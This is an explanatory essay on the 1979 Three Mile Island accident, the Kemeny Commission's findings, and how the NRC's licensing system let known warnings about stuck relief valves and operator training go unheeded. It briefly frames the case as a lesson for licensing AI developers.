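# Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission and the overhaul of reactor licensing after an accident

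## How American reactors were licensed before 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the second of its two reactors, TMI-2, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, had given the plant its operating license 13 months earlier. President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out what had gone wrong. The commission reported on October 30, 1979, and blamed the licensing system as well as the people in the control room. The NRC stopped issuing licenses while it rewrote its requirements.

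In *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, Walker (2004) calls the accident the single most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation, although it did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten the health of people nearby. The NRC's conduct in 1979 and 1980 is one well-documented example, from another industry, of how a regulator behaves after its first serious accident, which is relevant to proposals to license the developers of advanced artificial intelligence.

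### How a pressurized water reactor stays cool

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. TMI-2 was a pressurized water reactor, the more common of the two American designs. Its core consisted of tens of thousands of fuel rods, thin metal tubes that held the uranium. Pumps drove water through the core and around a closed loop at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which is high enough that water can reach 600 degrees Fahrenheit without boiling. The hot water then flowed through steam generators, where it heated the water in a second, separate loop through the walls of metal tubes. The water in the second loop boiled, and the steam drove the turbine. If the second loop stops carrying heat away, the water in the first loop gets hotter and expands, and its pressure rises.

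The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the pressure in the first loop steady. Water fills its lower part and steam its upper part. Electric heaters boil a little of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it. Operators also inferred from the tank's water level how much water the whole loop held, because in normal operation the only steam in the loop is at the top of the pressurizer.

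The pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) sits above the pressurizer. It opens automatically when the pressure passes a set limit, lets steam out through a pipe to a drain tank, and should close again when the pressure falls. Valves sometimes stick, so the designers put a second one, the block valve, in the same pipe. If the PORV sticks open, an operator can stop the leak by shutting the block valve from the control room. Until then, water keeps leaving the loop, much as it would through a broken pipe. Engineers call either event a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA).

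High-pressure injection (HPI) is the emergency system that replaces the lost water. When pressure in the loop drops below a set point, sensors start pumps that force water from a storage tank into the loop against the remaining pressure. The containment building, a sealed shell of thick concrete lined with steel, surrounds the reactor and its loop. It is meant to hold in radioactive material that has escaped from the fuel rods and then from the pipes.

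All this equipment matters even when the reactor is off. Control rods, which absorb the particles that sustain the chain reaction, can drop into the core and end the reaction within seconds. But the atoms that have already split leave radioactive fragments, which keep giving off heat as they decay, whatever the operators do. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and a little over 1 percent an hour later. The core of TMI-2 produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power, so 6 percent was more than 160 megawatts and 1 percent was nearly 28. If nobody replaces the water that this heat boils off, the top of the core is dry within hours. The dry fuel then overheats, its metal casing breaks down, and the fuel eventually melts. In the 1960s, nuclear experts jokingly called the extreme case, in which the molten core sinks through the floor of the plant and on toward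 China, the "China syndrome." Walker recounts that a thriller of that name, *The China Syndrome*, opened in American cinemas on March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 the regulator was a branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. Congress had created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for military purposes. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. The NRC's own history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), attributes this change mostly to Cold War prestige. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first, and nobody expected the United States to need the electricity soon.

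The 1954 law required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Its officials worried a good deal about regulating too much. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Officials also knew that a single bad accident could destroy the industry or set it back by years, so they had commercial as well as humane reasons to care about safety. But they lacked experience. Walker and Wellock list questions that nobody could yet answer with confidence, including how radiation changes the materials inside a reactor and how long steel would last under stress there.

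The AEC's licensing workload was light for some years. By 1962 only six privately owned plants, all fairly small, were supplying power to the grid. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and both orders and license applications to the AEC surged.

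Organized opposition grew along with reactor orders. Walker finds some truth in both the industry's complaint that the AEC was overzealous and critics' complaint that it was lax. The AEC often overrode the industry's views, but its double role inclined it to sympathize with the industry's concerns, and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed it hard to speed development. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told an industry meeting that October that the AEC would act as a referee and would not fight the industry's battles. He also enlarged the regulatory staff substantially, but neither step restored public confidence.

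For years the AEC, the Joint Committee and the industry had agreed that a separate regulator would be premature, because they feared it would be too strict. By 1973 they supported the idea. Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor, told a House committee that a split would "eliminate the appearance of regulatory and developmental conflicts". The word "appearance" fits the AEC's official position that promotion had never compromised safety and that the problem was public perception. President Nixon's bill of June 1973 was mainly intended to gather federal energy research into one agency in response to the energy crisis, and his administration gave little thought to the regulator that would be left over.

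The House passed the bill by 355 votes to 24. It met more opposition in Senate hearings, where Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety record, objected that the new agency would leave power with the same people who had performed badly at the AEC. The Senate voted to give technical and financial help to interveners, the citizens' groups and others who contest a license application. Representative Chet Holifield, a former chairman of the Joint Committee, had the public funding removed in the final negotiations. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975.

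The new agency's five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, decided by majority vote. An executive director for operations ran the agency from day to day, and an Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation licensed power plants. Nearly all of the roughly 2,000 staff came from the AEC's regulatory side, so Daniel Ford had been right about the personnel. The split removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power but left the method of licensing much as it was.

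### From application to operating license

A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. To get the permit, it submitted a safety analysis of the proposed plant. The regulatory staff examined the site, the construction specifications, the plan of operation and the safety features. Early on, vendors were proposing several quite different kinds of reactor, so the staff had few general standards to apply and judged each application on its own.

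The application went next to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts who did their own review. In the 1950s its advice and the staff's went straight to the commissioners for a decision. Later the commissioners delegated the decision to hearing boards drawn from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, but kept the right to review it. A board normally consisted of a lawyer and two people with technical training. It took evidence in public, and interveners could question the utility's witnesses. The law required a hearing before every construction permit, but the NRC had to hold one before an operating license only if somebody with a stake in the matter asked.

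Construction then took years. TMI-2 got its construction permit in 1969 and its operating license in February 1978. As a plant neared completion, the utility submitted a final safety analysis describing what it had built, and the staff and the Advisory Committee reviewed the case again. If they found that the plant fully met the requirements, the utility could load fuel and start up.

The important feature of this sequence is how much it left for the second step. A utility did not need final technical data to get a construction permit. It needed to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". AEC officials knew that this was open to dispute. According to Walker and Wellock, they saw no alternative, given how young the technology was and how firmly the government had committed itself to developing it fast. If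 they had insisted on settling every safety question first, they thought, nobody would have built the plants from which the answers had to come. The two steps let construction begin while research continued, and the AEC could order changes to the plans along the way. (The Kemeny Commission would later take a much less kind view of this arrangement.)

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie in Michigan. The Advisory Committee had reservations about its safety, but the AEC granted the permit, which infuriated the Joint Committee. Labor unions challenged the permit and won in a federal appeals court in 1960. The company and the government appealed to the Supreme Court, which in 1961 upheld the AEC's view that the definitive finding on safety could wait for the operating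 license. The episode also established that the Advisory Committee's advice carried weight but was not binding.

Regulators had no formula for determining "undue risk". C. Rogers McCullough, the Advisory Committee's chairman, told Congress in 1956 that because there was so little operating experience, deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

### What an applicant had to prove

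By the 1970s regulators had turned much of that judgment into rules, and a few terms from those rules come up often in arguments about the accident.

A design-basis accident is one that a plant must be shown on paper to withstand before it is licensed. The standard example is the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling loop. The utility had to calculate how fast the water would escape and how quickly the emergency pumps would replace it, and to show that the metal casing of the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit throughout. The designers reasoned that a plant able to survive the biggest break could also cope with smaller ones.

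The applicant then had to assume that one component also failed just when the plant needed it, and check that the rest could still do the job. This is called a single-failure analysis. If a pipe breaks and one of the HPI pumps does not start, for example, the remaining pumps must be able to keep the core covered, which is why the plant has more than one. The analysis does not cover two components failing independently, because that is considered very unlikely. If each of two pumps independently fails to start once in a thousand attempts, both will fail together about once in a million. This calculation does not hold if the failures share a cause, such as a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps.

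The NRC could not examine every part of a nuclear plant with equal care, so it concentrated on the equipment the plant relied on to survive its design-basis accidents. It classed this equipment as "safety-related" and required it to meet strict design criteria, with close review and inspection. High-pressure injection (HPI) pumps were safety-related, but the turbine was not, because a plant needs it to generate electricity and not to protect the core.

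The NRC called a safety problem common to several plants a generic safety issue, and it could keep licensing those plants while the issue remained open. For example, specialists had argued since the late 1960s about what would happen if the control rods failed to drop during an ordinary disturbance, such as the loss of the turbine, and they had not settled the question by 1979. It made sense to handle such questions centrally, because otherwise every hearing board in the country would have had to take them up afresh. When the NRC did settle one, it could impose the answer on plants that were already licensed or under construction, a requirement engineers call a backfit.

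When the accident happened, the United States had 72 operating reactors. Another 92 plants had construction permits but still needed operating licenses before they could load fuel.

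## Why the Kemeny Commission did not stop at operator error

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to TMI-2's steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and the reactor followed within seconds. Pressure in the first loop, which engineers call the primary loop, had already jumped, so the relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open and the loop began to lose water. High-pressure injection started automatically about two minutes later to replace the water. Soon afterwards the operators cut it back, because the water level in the pressurizer was climbing and they took this to mean that the loop was too full. The level was climbing because pressure had fallen so far that water in the loop was boiling, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, toward the open valve. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by shutting the block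 valve, and by then the top of the core was dry.

At a press conference two months after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, argued that the operators had caused the accident by failing to follow procedures. It said that one valve had failed, but that the plant had planned ways of coping with this. The sociologist Charles Perrow recounts this in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and adds that Britain's energy secretary blamed the accident on "stupid errors".

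The Kemeny Commission accepted part of the company's case. It found that if the operators or their supervisors had kept high-pressure injection running through the early stages, the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident". But the operators had not designed their training or instruments, so the Commission also asked why they had reduced the flow of water.

### Twelve members and six months

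President Carter set up the Commission two weeks after the accident and gave it about six months. Most of its 12 members came from outside the nuclear field. Kemeny was a mathematician. Bruce Babbitt was the governor of Arizona, Patrick Haggerty had led the electronics company Texas Instruments, Lloyd McBride ran the steelworkers' union, and Russell Peterson ran the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. Harry McPherson was a Washington lawyer. Carolyn Lewis taught journalism, Paul Marks taught medicine, and Cora Marrett taught sociology. Anne Trunk lived in Middletown, near the plant. The exceptions were Thomas Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, and Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons.

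The commission had to rely on its staff for the engineering. Perrow writes that even its scientists could not read the tiny details on a chart of the plant's plumbing when they tried to trace parts of the system. But few of the members had spent their careers assuming that the licensing system worked.

Carter's instructions probably mattered as much as his choice of people. He asked the Commission to find the technical causes of the accident and to assess the utility, the emergency response, how well officials had informed the public, and how the NRC had licensed and inspected this plant. So the Commission never had to justify investigating the regulator. Congress gave it subpoena power. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and its members heard sworn testimony in public hearings.

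The Commission did not study the whole industry, nuclear waste or the spread of weapons. It took no position on whether the United States should go on using nuclear power, a question it thought required a much broader investigation. When it called for fundamental changes in the nuclear industry as well as in the NRC, it added the condition "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". It needed that condition because it had looked closely at only one accident at one plant.

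The commissioners did not agree about everything. Six gave joint supplemental views, and Babbitt and Kemeny gave separate ones. These views are in the record of a joint hearing of the U.S. Congress on October 31, 1979, the day after the Commission reported.

### What the operators had to go on

The operators had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations, according to *Energy*, a Time news story on the Commission's findings. The training program at Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, met the NRC's standards, but the Commission called those standards "shallow". The NRC required no minimum level of education. The course put little emphasis on the fundamentals of how a reactor works, and the instructors had no more formal education than their students. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if his average mark was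 high enough.

The TMI operators' above-average scores on the NRC's licensing examination made the accident reflect worse on the agency. Either the examination did not measure the ability to handle an accident like this one, or operators at many other plants would have done no better. If the scores had been poor, the utility could have replaced the operators and other plants could have carried on as before.

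Operators practiced emergencies on a simulator that Babcock and Wilcox ran, a computer-driven copy of a control room. Before the accident, the simulator could not reproduce a pressurizer level that rises while the pressure falls, which is what the operators saw at TMI-2. Trainees did learn to fear too much water. If water fills the pressurizer completely, which operators call "going solid", no cushion of steam is left to absorb changes in volume, and the pressure can swing hard enough to damage parts of the system. Operators could avoid going solid by cutting back high-pressure injection (HPI).

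The written procedures were not much help either. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1979), the NRC's panel of outside experts, criticized two of them in a letter to the NRC's chairman that November. The procedure for a loss of coolant gave confusing symptoms and instructions for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. The other had operators control the pressurizer's water level, which the Committee thought unacceptable for any leak there. The utility had written these procedures itself, and the NRC required it to follow them without having approved them.

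In the control room, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Perrow writes that they had to turn alarms off. The utility had installed an indicator for the PORV on TMI-2 after the valve failed once before. But the indicator showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to open or close, and on March 28 it made the open valve appear closed. A hot drain pipe should have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking for some weeks, so the operators could not rely on that check. They could read the temperature and pressure of the loop, but no instrument combined the two to show that the water was boiling, and none directly measured the water level in the core. The computer's printer jammed, and at one point the printout was an hour and a half behind.

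Operators could easily explain away a true reading in these conditions. One later testified that when an instrument recorded a spike in pressure, "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible malfunction. Perrow finds this reasonable because other instruments were malfunctioning.

The Commission criticized the operators. Perrow, who thinks it blamed them more than anyone else, notes that it said they "should have known" that they had a loss-of-coolant accident and were "oblivious" for over four hours to the danger of uncovering the core. The Essex Corporation, a consultancy working for the NRC, was more lenient, concluding that the human errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" and blaming the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training.

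The difference between them is smaller than it looks. Both thought that the operators had acted wrongly and that other people had made it likely. The Commission's view seems the safer one, because some mistakes at TMI-2 had little to do with training or instruments. After a routine test, for instance, someone had left two valves closed that should have been open. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and operators testified that they expected to find one or two out of position at times. (Perrow reports that this particular slip was not thought an important cause of the accident.)

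### Where the warnings stopped

Another plant's operators had already made the same mistake. Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio, also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. On September 24, 1977, its pilot-operated relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while pressure in the reactor fell, and the operators cut back high-pressure injection. Luckily, the reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, so it produced far less decay heat. The operators discovered the open valve in about 20 minutes and shut off the leak before it damaged the core. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear critic, notes in *TMI Lessons* that two of the five operators present had engineering degrees, and that the one who worked out what was happening had only finished high school.

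Operators at two different plants saw the same misleading readings and responded in the same way. This is strong evidence against the idea that a few careless operators at TMI caused the accident.

Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. He was worried by what the operators had done, and suggested that the company warn every plant with this kind of equipment. According to Perrow, only one colleague replied to Kelly's memorandum, and that colleague had misunderstood it. Bert Dunn, who was responsible for the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter. In February 1978, 13 months before the accident, he wrote that if Davis-Besse had been running at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He wanted the company to give operators clear instructions about when they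 could cut back HPI.

His memorandum went to the part of the company that dealt with customers. People there worried that leaving HPI on would make the system go solid, and they asked Bruce Karrasch, a manager on the engineering side, to settle the question. Karrasch said he had given it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Colleagues pressed for an answer for months. Eventually one of them, Frank Walters, met Karrasch at a water cooler, and Karrasch told him something to the effect that it was okay, there was no problem. Walters did not know whether he meant that the system would not go solid or that the core would stay covered, and he left the matter unresolved. The company's training department had meanwhile assured the engineers that operators already learned not to cut back HPI during a LOCA. After the accident, the company quickly sent out the instructions.

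Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, came to the same worry independently of Davis-Besse, by studying how a small leak would behave in a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. He described how a rising pressurizer level could lead operators to cut back HPI while the core was losing water. Perrow writes that the NRC received the analysis in November 1977 and acknowledged the problem but kept it to itself. Babcock and Wilcox received the analysis in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

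In January 1978 an NRC official wrote a note warning that the pressurizer level might mislead operators into cutting back the water. The note stayed inside the agency. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, could not get his superiors to act on his concerns about Davis-Besse. He finally took them to two of the five commissioners about a week before the accident, too late to make any difference.

The Kemeny Commission counted nine earlier cases in which a PORV had stuck open, while Perrow puts the number of earlier failures at 11 or more. Either figure is high enough that operator training should have routinely covered a stuck valve.

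In a narrow sense, the news from Davis-Besse did reach TMI. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the NRC circulated a monthly listing to the plants. After the accident, Metropolitan Edison brought a $4 billion claim against the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse. According to Devanney, the court noted that the event had appeared in one of these listings and held that the NRC could decide how much information to pass on. But operators still needed someone to draw the lesson from the event and instruct them to leave the pumps running.

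Most of the warnings failed at that step. Kelly, Dunn, Michelson and Creswell understood that something was wrong, but none could instruct a plant. The people who could were busy with other work. Karrasch denied any failure of communication and said the matter had been a low priority. He listed the high priorities that had occupied his office, and Perrow takes him to mean that new NRC safety standards had forced the office to take them on. This defense is self-serving, but it may well be true.

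### Was the accident "eventually inevitable"?

The Commission concluded that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like the one at TMI was "eventually inevitable". Read literally, this is a weak claim, because any accident with a fixed chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen if enough reactors run for long enough. The rate matters more, and a regulator might treat a rare accident very differently from a more frequent one. Devanney gives one serious release per 17,000 years of reactor operation as an example of the industry's estimates, and about one per 4,000 as the actual record. With the 72 reactors that the United States had in 1979, the first figure would mean one such accident in about 236 years and the second one in about 56.

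The better reason for believing the Commission is that the failures at TMI-2 were not independent. A PORV that sticks open makes the pressurizer level rise, and operators who have learned to fear a full pressurizer respond by cutting back the emergency water (HPI). The first failure brings on the second, so the two are not the unlikely coincidence that single-failure analysis leaves out. Unless somebody notices the leak in time, the chance of the whole sequence is not much smaller than the chance that the valve sticks while the reactor is at high power. PORVs had stuck often enough to make that chance worryingly high.

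Investigators from the NRC's own Office of Inspection and Enforcement had given a different account in August 1979, in a report known as NUREG-0600. They looked only at what the utility had done before and during the accident, and listed 36 potential violations. The NRC then fined the utility for 17 violations and lesser infractions. Time gives the proposed fine as $155,000, the most the law allowed. The investigators noticed that the operators had a "mindset" that they must avoid going solid "at almost any cost", but Devanney complains that they never admitted in some 800 pages that this mindset came from training the NRC had approved and required.

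The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made a similar criticism more politely. It called NUREG-0600, the investigators' report, "less than satisfactory" and its title misleading, mostly because of the narrow scope the NRC had set in advance. It also worried about the lesson people would draw, because no written procedure can cover every sequence of events, and an operator with good reason to depart from one should be free to use his judgment, subject to later review. If the NRC treated every departure as a violation, operators would have a reason to follow a wrong instruction. NUREG-0600 may accurately list what the utility did wrong, but it cannot show that the operators were the root of the problem, since the investigators did not examine the alternatives.

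Perrow disagreed with the Commission from the other direction. He had written a paper for it on the organizational side of the accident. *A Career That's No Accident*, an IEEE Spectrum profile of him, says he had never thought about industrial accidents before he was asked to write it. The work led him to a general theory, which he set out in his 1981 article and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

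Perrow thinks some systems are so complex that small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand while they are happening. A system is also "tightly coupled" if trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest and leaves little time to step in. The steam generators in a Babcock and Wilcox plant could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 in other designs. In a system with both features, Perrow argues, a serious accident is "normal", meaning that it is bound to happen at some plant at some time, even if everyone is competent. Better training and equipment will prevent some accidents, but added safety devices also add complexity. The faults at TMI-2 did not shock him, because he saw similar ones throughout industry. Ammonia plants, though a mature technology, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months.

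Perrow's claim is much stronger than the Commission's. The Commission thought the accident was inevitable given bad training, a confusing control room and ignored warnings, all of which people could fix. Perrow thought something like it would happen even if they did. He criticized the Commission's talk of failed communication, comparing it to phlogiston, the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain fire. He argued that after any accident, investigators search until they find something that can pass for an ignored warning, even though it was one message among thousands beforehand.

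Andrew Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not, at least in Perrow's sense. He argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident, as they do many other disasters. He also thinks Perrow's theory fits relatively few accidents, so losing its main example is rather serious. Hopkins thinks Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and says the management explanation does this equally well.

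Hopkins seems to have the better case about the warnings. Perrow calls Michelson's description of the accident "remarkably prescient", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such accidents are unforeseeable. The point about thousands of messages is somewhat persuasive for the monthly listings, but less so for Dunn's memorandum. Dunn was responsible for emergency cooling, and in the memorandum he identified the danger and proposed a remedy. His colleagues pressed for an answer for months. Perrow also reports that after the accident Babcock and Wilcox arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that the plant depended less on the PORV. The PORV was a known weak point, and the company could have made this modest change earlier.

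Perrow has one good reply. At a hearing, a member of the Commission observed that operators must decide whether to cut back HPI before they can know that it is the wrong decision, and a Babcock and Wilcox engineer agreed. The new instructions told operators to leave HPI on. According to Perrow, these instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them several months later, and the experts revised them back toward the old ones. So Dunn's warning, had the company passed it on in 1978, might have prevented this accident and made a different one more likely. That supports a weaker version of Perrow's theory, in which fixing one accident sequence can open up another, but it does not show that no one could have prevented the accident at TMI-2.

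### What the critics and later inquiries made of the findings

In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that the Commission's members had avoided clear answers. As evidence, he noted that Congress praised the findings, the industry was relieved, and opponents of nuclear power felt that the Commission had confirmed what they had said for years. He objected most that the Commission had demanded fundamental changes without calling for a moratorium on new plants until those changes were made. He also thought that it had read its mandate too narrowly by declining to consider whether better sources of electricity could replace nuclear power, and that it had neglected citizens' rights in the NRC's proceedings, such as public funding for interveners and protection for whistleblowers.

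Nader also objected to the Commission's statement that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems", pointing out that some machines put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them. He is right about that sentence, but the Commission made the same point in detail in its own findings on the control room, so the fault lies more in its summary than in its case. His charge of evasiveness is more persuasive, because a commission that doubts whether an agency can ensure safety with its present staff and attitudes should say what ought to happen to new plants in the meantime.

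Devanney complains that nobody was punished. He would have fired the managers at Babcock and Wilcox who let Dunn's warning lapse, along with everyone at the NRC who failed to act on Michelson's analysis or Creswell's complaints. The Commission blamed organizations and attitudes more than individuals. That probably helped it explain the accident, because each of these people had a plausible reason for doing nothing. But it also left them largely unaccountable.

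The NRC paid for a second large inquiry, under ground rules meant to give it an outsider's view. Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led it and reported in January 1980. Like the Commission, he and his staff found a chain of missed warnings and concluded that the main weakness was in management, not hardware. They wrote that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation "it could happen again". They calculated that if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, a substantial part of the fuel would have begun to melt. Cleanup crews discovered years later that part of the core had in fact melted.

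Rogovin's agreement with Kemeny carries some weight because the NRC paid for his inquiry and he still found against the agency. But the two inquiries shared many witnesses and documents, so they were not fully independent.

In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office), compared eight investigations of the accident and found that they varied in depth but were generally consistent. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failure, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The auditors' own reports from before the accident had identified many of the same problems. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but the auditors found that it had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and designing reactors.

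## How licensing crowded out safety at the regulator

The Kemeny Commission tried to explain how a safety agency could have known about so many of these deficiencies and treated so few as important. It made two separate charges, which people often treat as one.

The first finding on the NRC in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* is that the agency was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". The Kemeny Commission seems to have meant problems that no single license application raised, such as faults common to many plants and the safety of plants already running.

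The Commission also thought that the NRC's reliance on categories such as "safety-related" had led the industry to "merely comply with NRC regulations and to equate that compliance with operational safety". The Commission's overview chapter on the agency, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, adds that the "vast body of regulations" tended to narrow the industry's attention to meeting them.

A preoccupation with licensing and inadequate safety rules are separate faults. If the NRC had moved half its licensing staff to supervising running plants in 1978 and told them to check those plants against the existing rules, it would have corrected its preoccupation with licensing. But the inspectors would still have passed over the relief valve that stuck open, because the rules did not cover it. Better rules would also have done little if nobody checked that plants followed them.

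### The pull of the next license

More than half of the plants the NRC dealt with were still under construction, so they had no fuel and could not yet hurt anyone. But each had an owner who wanted a license and would lose money waiting for it. Nobody pressed the agency in the same way to re-examine a plant that was running normally.

TMI-2's license shows how a safety question could drop out of the process. In 1976, during the operating license review, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation, as it had in at least one other review. The NRC's staff classified this as a generic issue, so Metropolitan Edison no longer had to resolve it to get the license. According to the Kemeny Commission, the plant received its license two years later with the issue unresolved.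 The study might not have found the sequence of events that occurred on March 28, but the classification meant that nobody had to do it before the plant started up.

The Kemeny Commission would have accepted generic issues if the NRC had had a strict procedure for resolving them on time. But some stayed open for many years, including the old question of control rods that fail to drop. The Commission suspected that labeling an issue generic offered "a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question". The incentives make this plausible. An applicant who cannot get a license without an answer has a good reason to pay for the research. Once the question is generic, the applicant gets the license anyway, and the research competes with the agency's other work.

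In 1984 an NRC spokesperson said that generic issues had been "developed deliberately as an accommodation to the nuclear power industry", according to POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The remark deserves less weight than the record of TMI-2, because it came five years after the accident and POGO, a watchdog group, was arguing a case against the NRC. It also omits the legitimate reasons for handling such questions centrally.

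Open safety questions caused a second problem after the NRC licensed a plant, when the Division of Project Management had to hand it over to the Division of Operating Reactors, which had the technical expertise to supervise it. Plants often got their licenses with safety items still open, and if there were many, Operating Reactors might refuse to take the plant over. The Kemeny Commission described such a plant as being in a regulatory "limbo", with too little attention from either division. TMI-2 was still in limbo on the day of the accident, 13 months after it got its license. The Commission did not show that a prompt handover would have prevented the accident, since the new supervisors would still have had to learn about the near miss at Davis-Besse and see that it applied to TMI-2. But limbo is probably the Commission's clearest example of the NRC's preoccupation with licensing, because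 the NRC had licensed the plant without settling who would supervise it.

The five NRC commissioners could have corrected this, but their role in licensing helped keep them from doing so. They could sit as the final judges of a contested license, and to stay impartial they had adopted strict rules against discussing licensing issues with some of their key staff. The Kemeny Commission thought these rules unnecessarily severe. Yet the commissioners had delegated most of the judging to an appeal board. They decided about 25 percent of licensing cases themselves, and even that figure was misleadingly high because it included export decisions and others of little significance. One commissioner told Congress that they had been too little involved in setting safety policy.

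### What the NRC learned from running plants

The NRC received an enormous amount of information about plant performance but had no systematic way of checking it for danger signals. The General Accounting Office criticized this in 1978, but the NRC had not corrected it by the time of the accident. The inspection office relied on individual staff members to remember earlier events and notice a pattern.

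Utilities wrote the reports and were not always candid in them. The Kemeny Commission noted that a utility or reactor vendor often had a strong financial reason not to report a problem that might bring stricter requirements. The NRC, in turn, did not always pass on the important part. Its published description of the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse was headed "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted high-pressure injection (HPI), which was the new and dangerous part. A reader at another plant would have learned that a valve had stuck, which had happened before. The omission weakens a court's later point against Metropolitan Edison that the NRC had circulated news of the event.

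Inspection had similar gaps. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for TMI-2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment. The PORV had been leaking for some weeks by March 28, so an inspector who examined the plant might have noticed the leak, but he would also have had to treat it as important.

This inspector's laxity was common in his office. The General Accounting Office reported in 1978 that inspectors did little independent testing of construction work and relied heavily on utilities' evaluations of themselves. In a survey the NRC commissioned the same year, a majority of inspectors felt their procedures were unclear and gave too little technical guidance. The Kemeny Commission blamed a manual so long that many inspectors did not understand exactly what they were supposed to do.

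The NRC also made little use of its power to fine. In early 1979 the General Accounting Office cited cases in which the inspection office had treated a continuing violation as a single one, taken too long to impose a penalty, or reduced a penalty to spare the utility financial hardship. An agency that depends on utilities to report their own faults may have some reason to be lenient, because heavy fines could discourage reporting. But it then needs another way to find faults, and the NRC did not have a good one.

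### Safety review after the money was spent

The Kemeny Commission also found that two-step licensing could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes, because the utility had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars by the time of the full safety review at the second step.

This would happen even to a regulator with no sympathy for the industry, as long as it weighed costs against benefits. A design change costs less while the plant is still on paper than it does once the concrete has set. If the value of its safety benefit falls between those two costs, the change would go into a plant that the NRC reviewed early and stay out of an identical plant that it reviewed late. If moving a pipe costs $1 million on the drawings and $20 million in the finished building, a late reviewer will reject a move that brings $10 million of benefit. The reviewer will have weighed costs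 and benefits correctly, but the plant will be less safe than it could have been.

The Commission found only that economic considerations "may" influence the NRC's review, and it did not identify any change that the NRC rejected at TMI-2 on economic grounds. Its evidence on backfits is more concrete. In 1975 the agency issued a Standard Review Plan, a set of criteria for judging applications, and decided not to apply it to plants that already had construction permits. TMI-2 had held one since 1969. So in 1978 the NRC licensed a new plant to operate without holding it to criteria that had existed for about three years.

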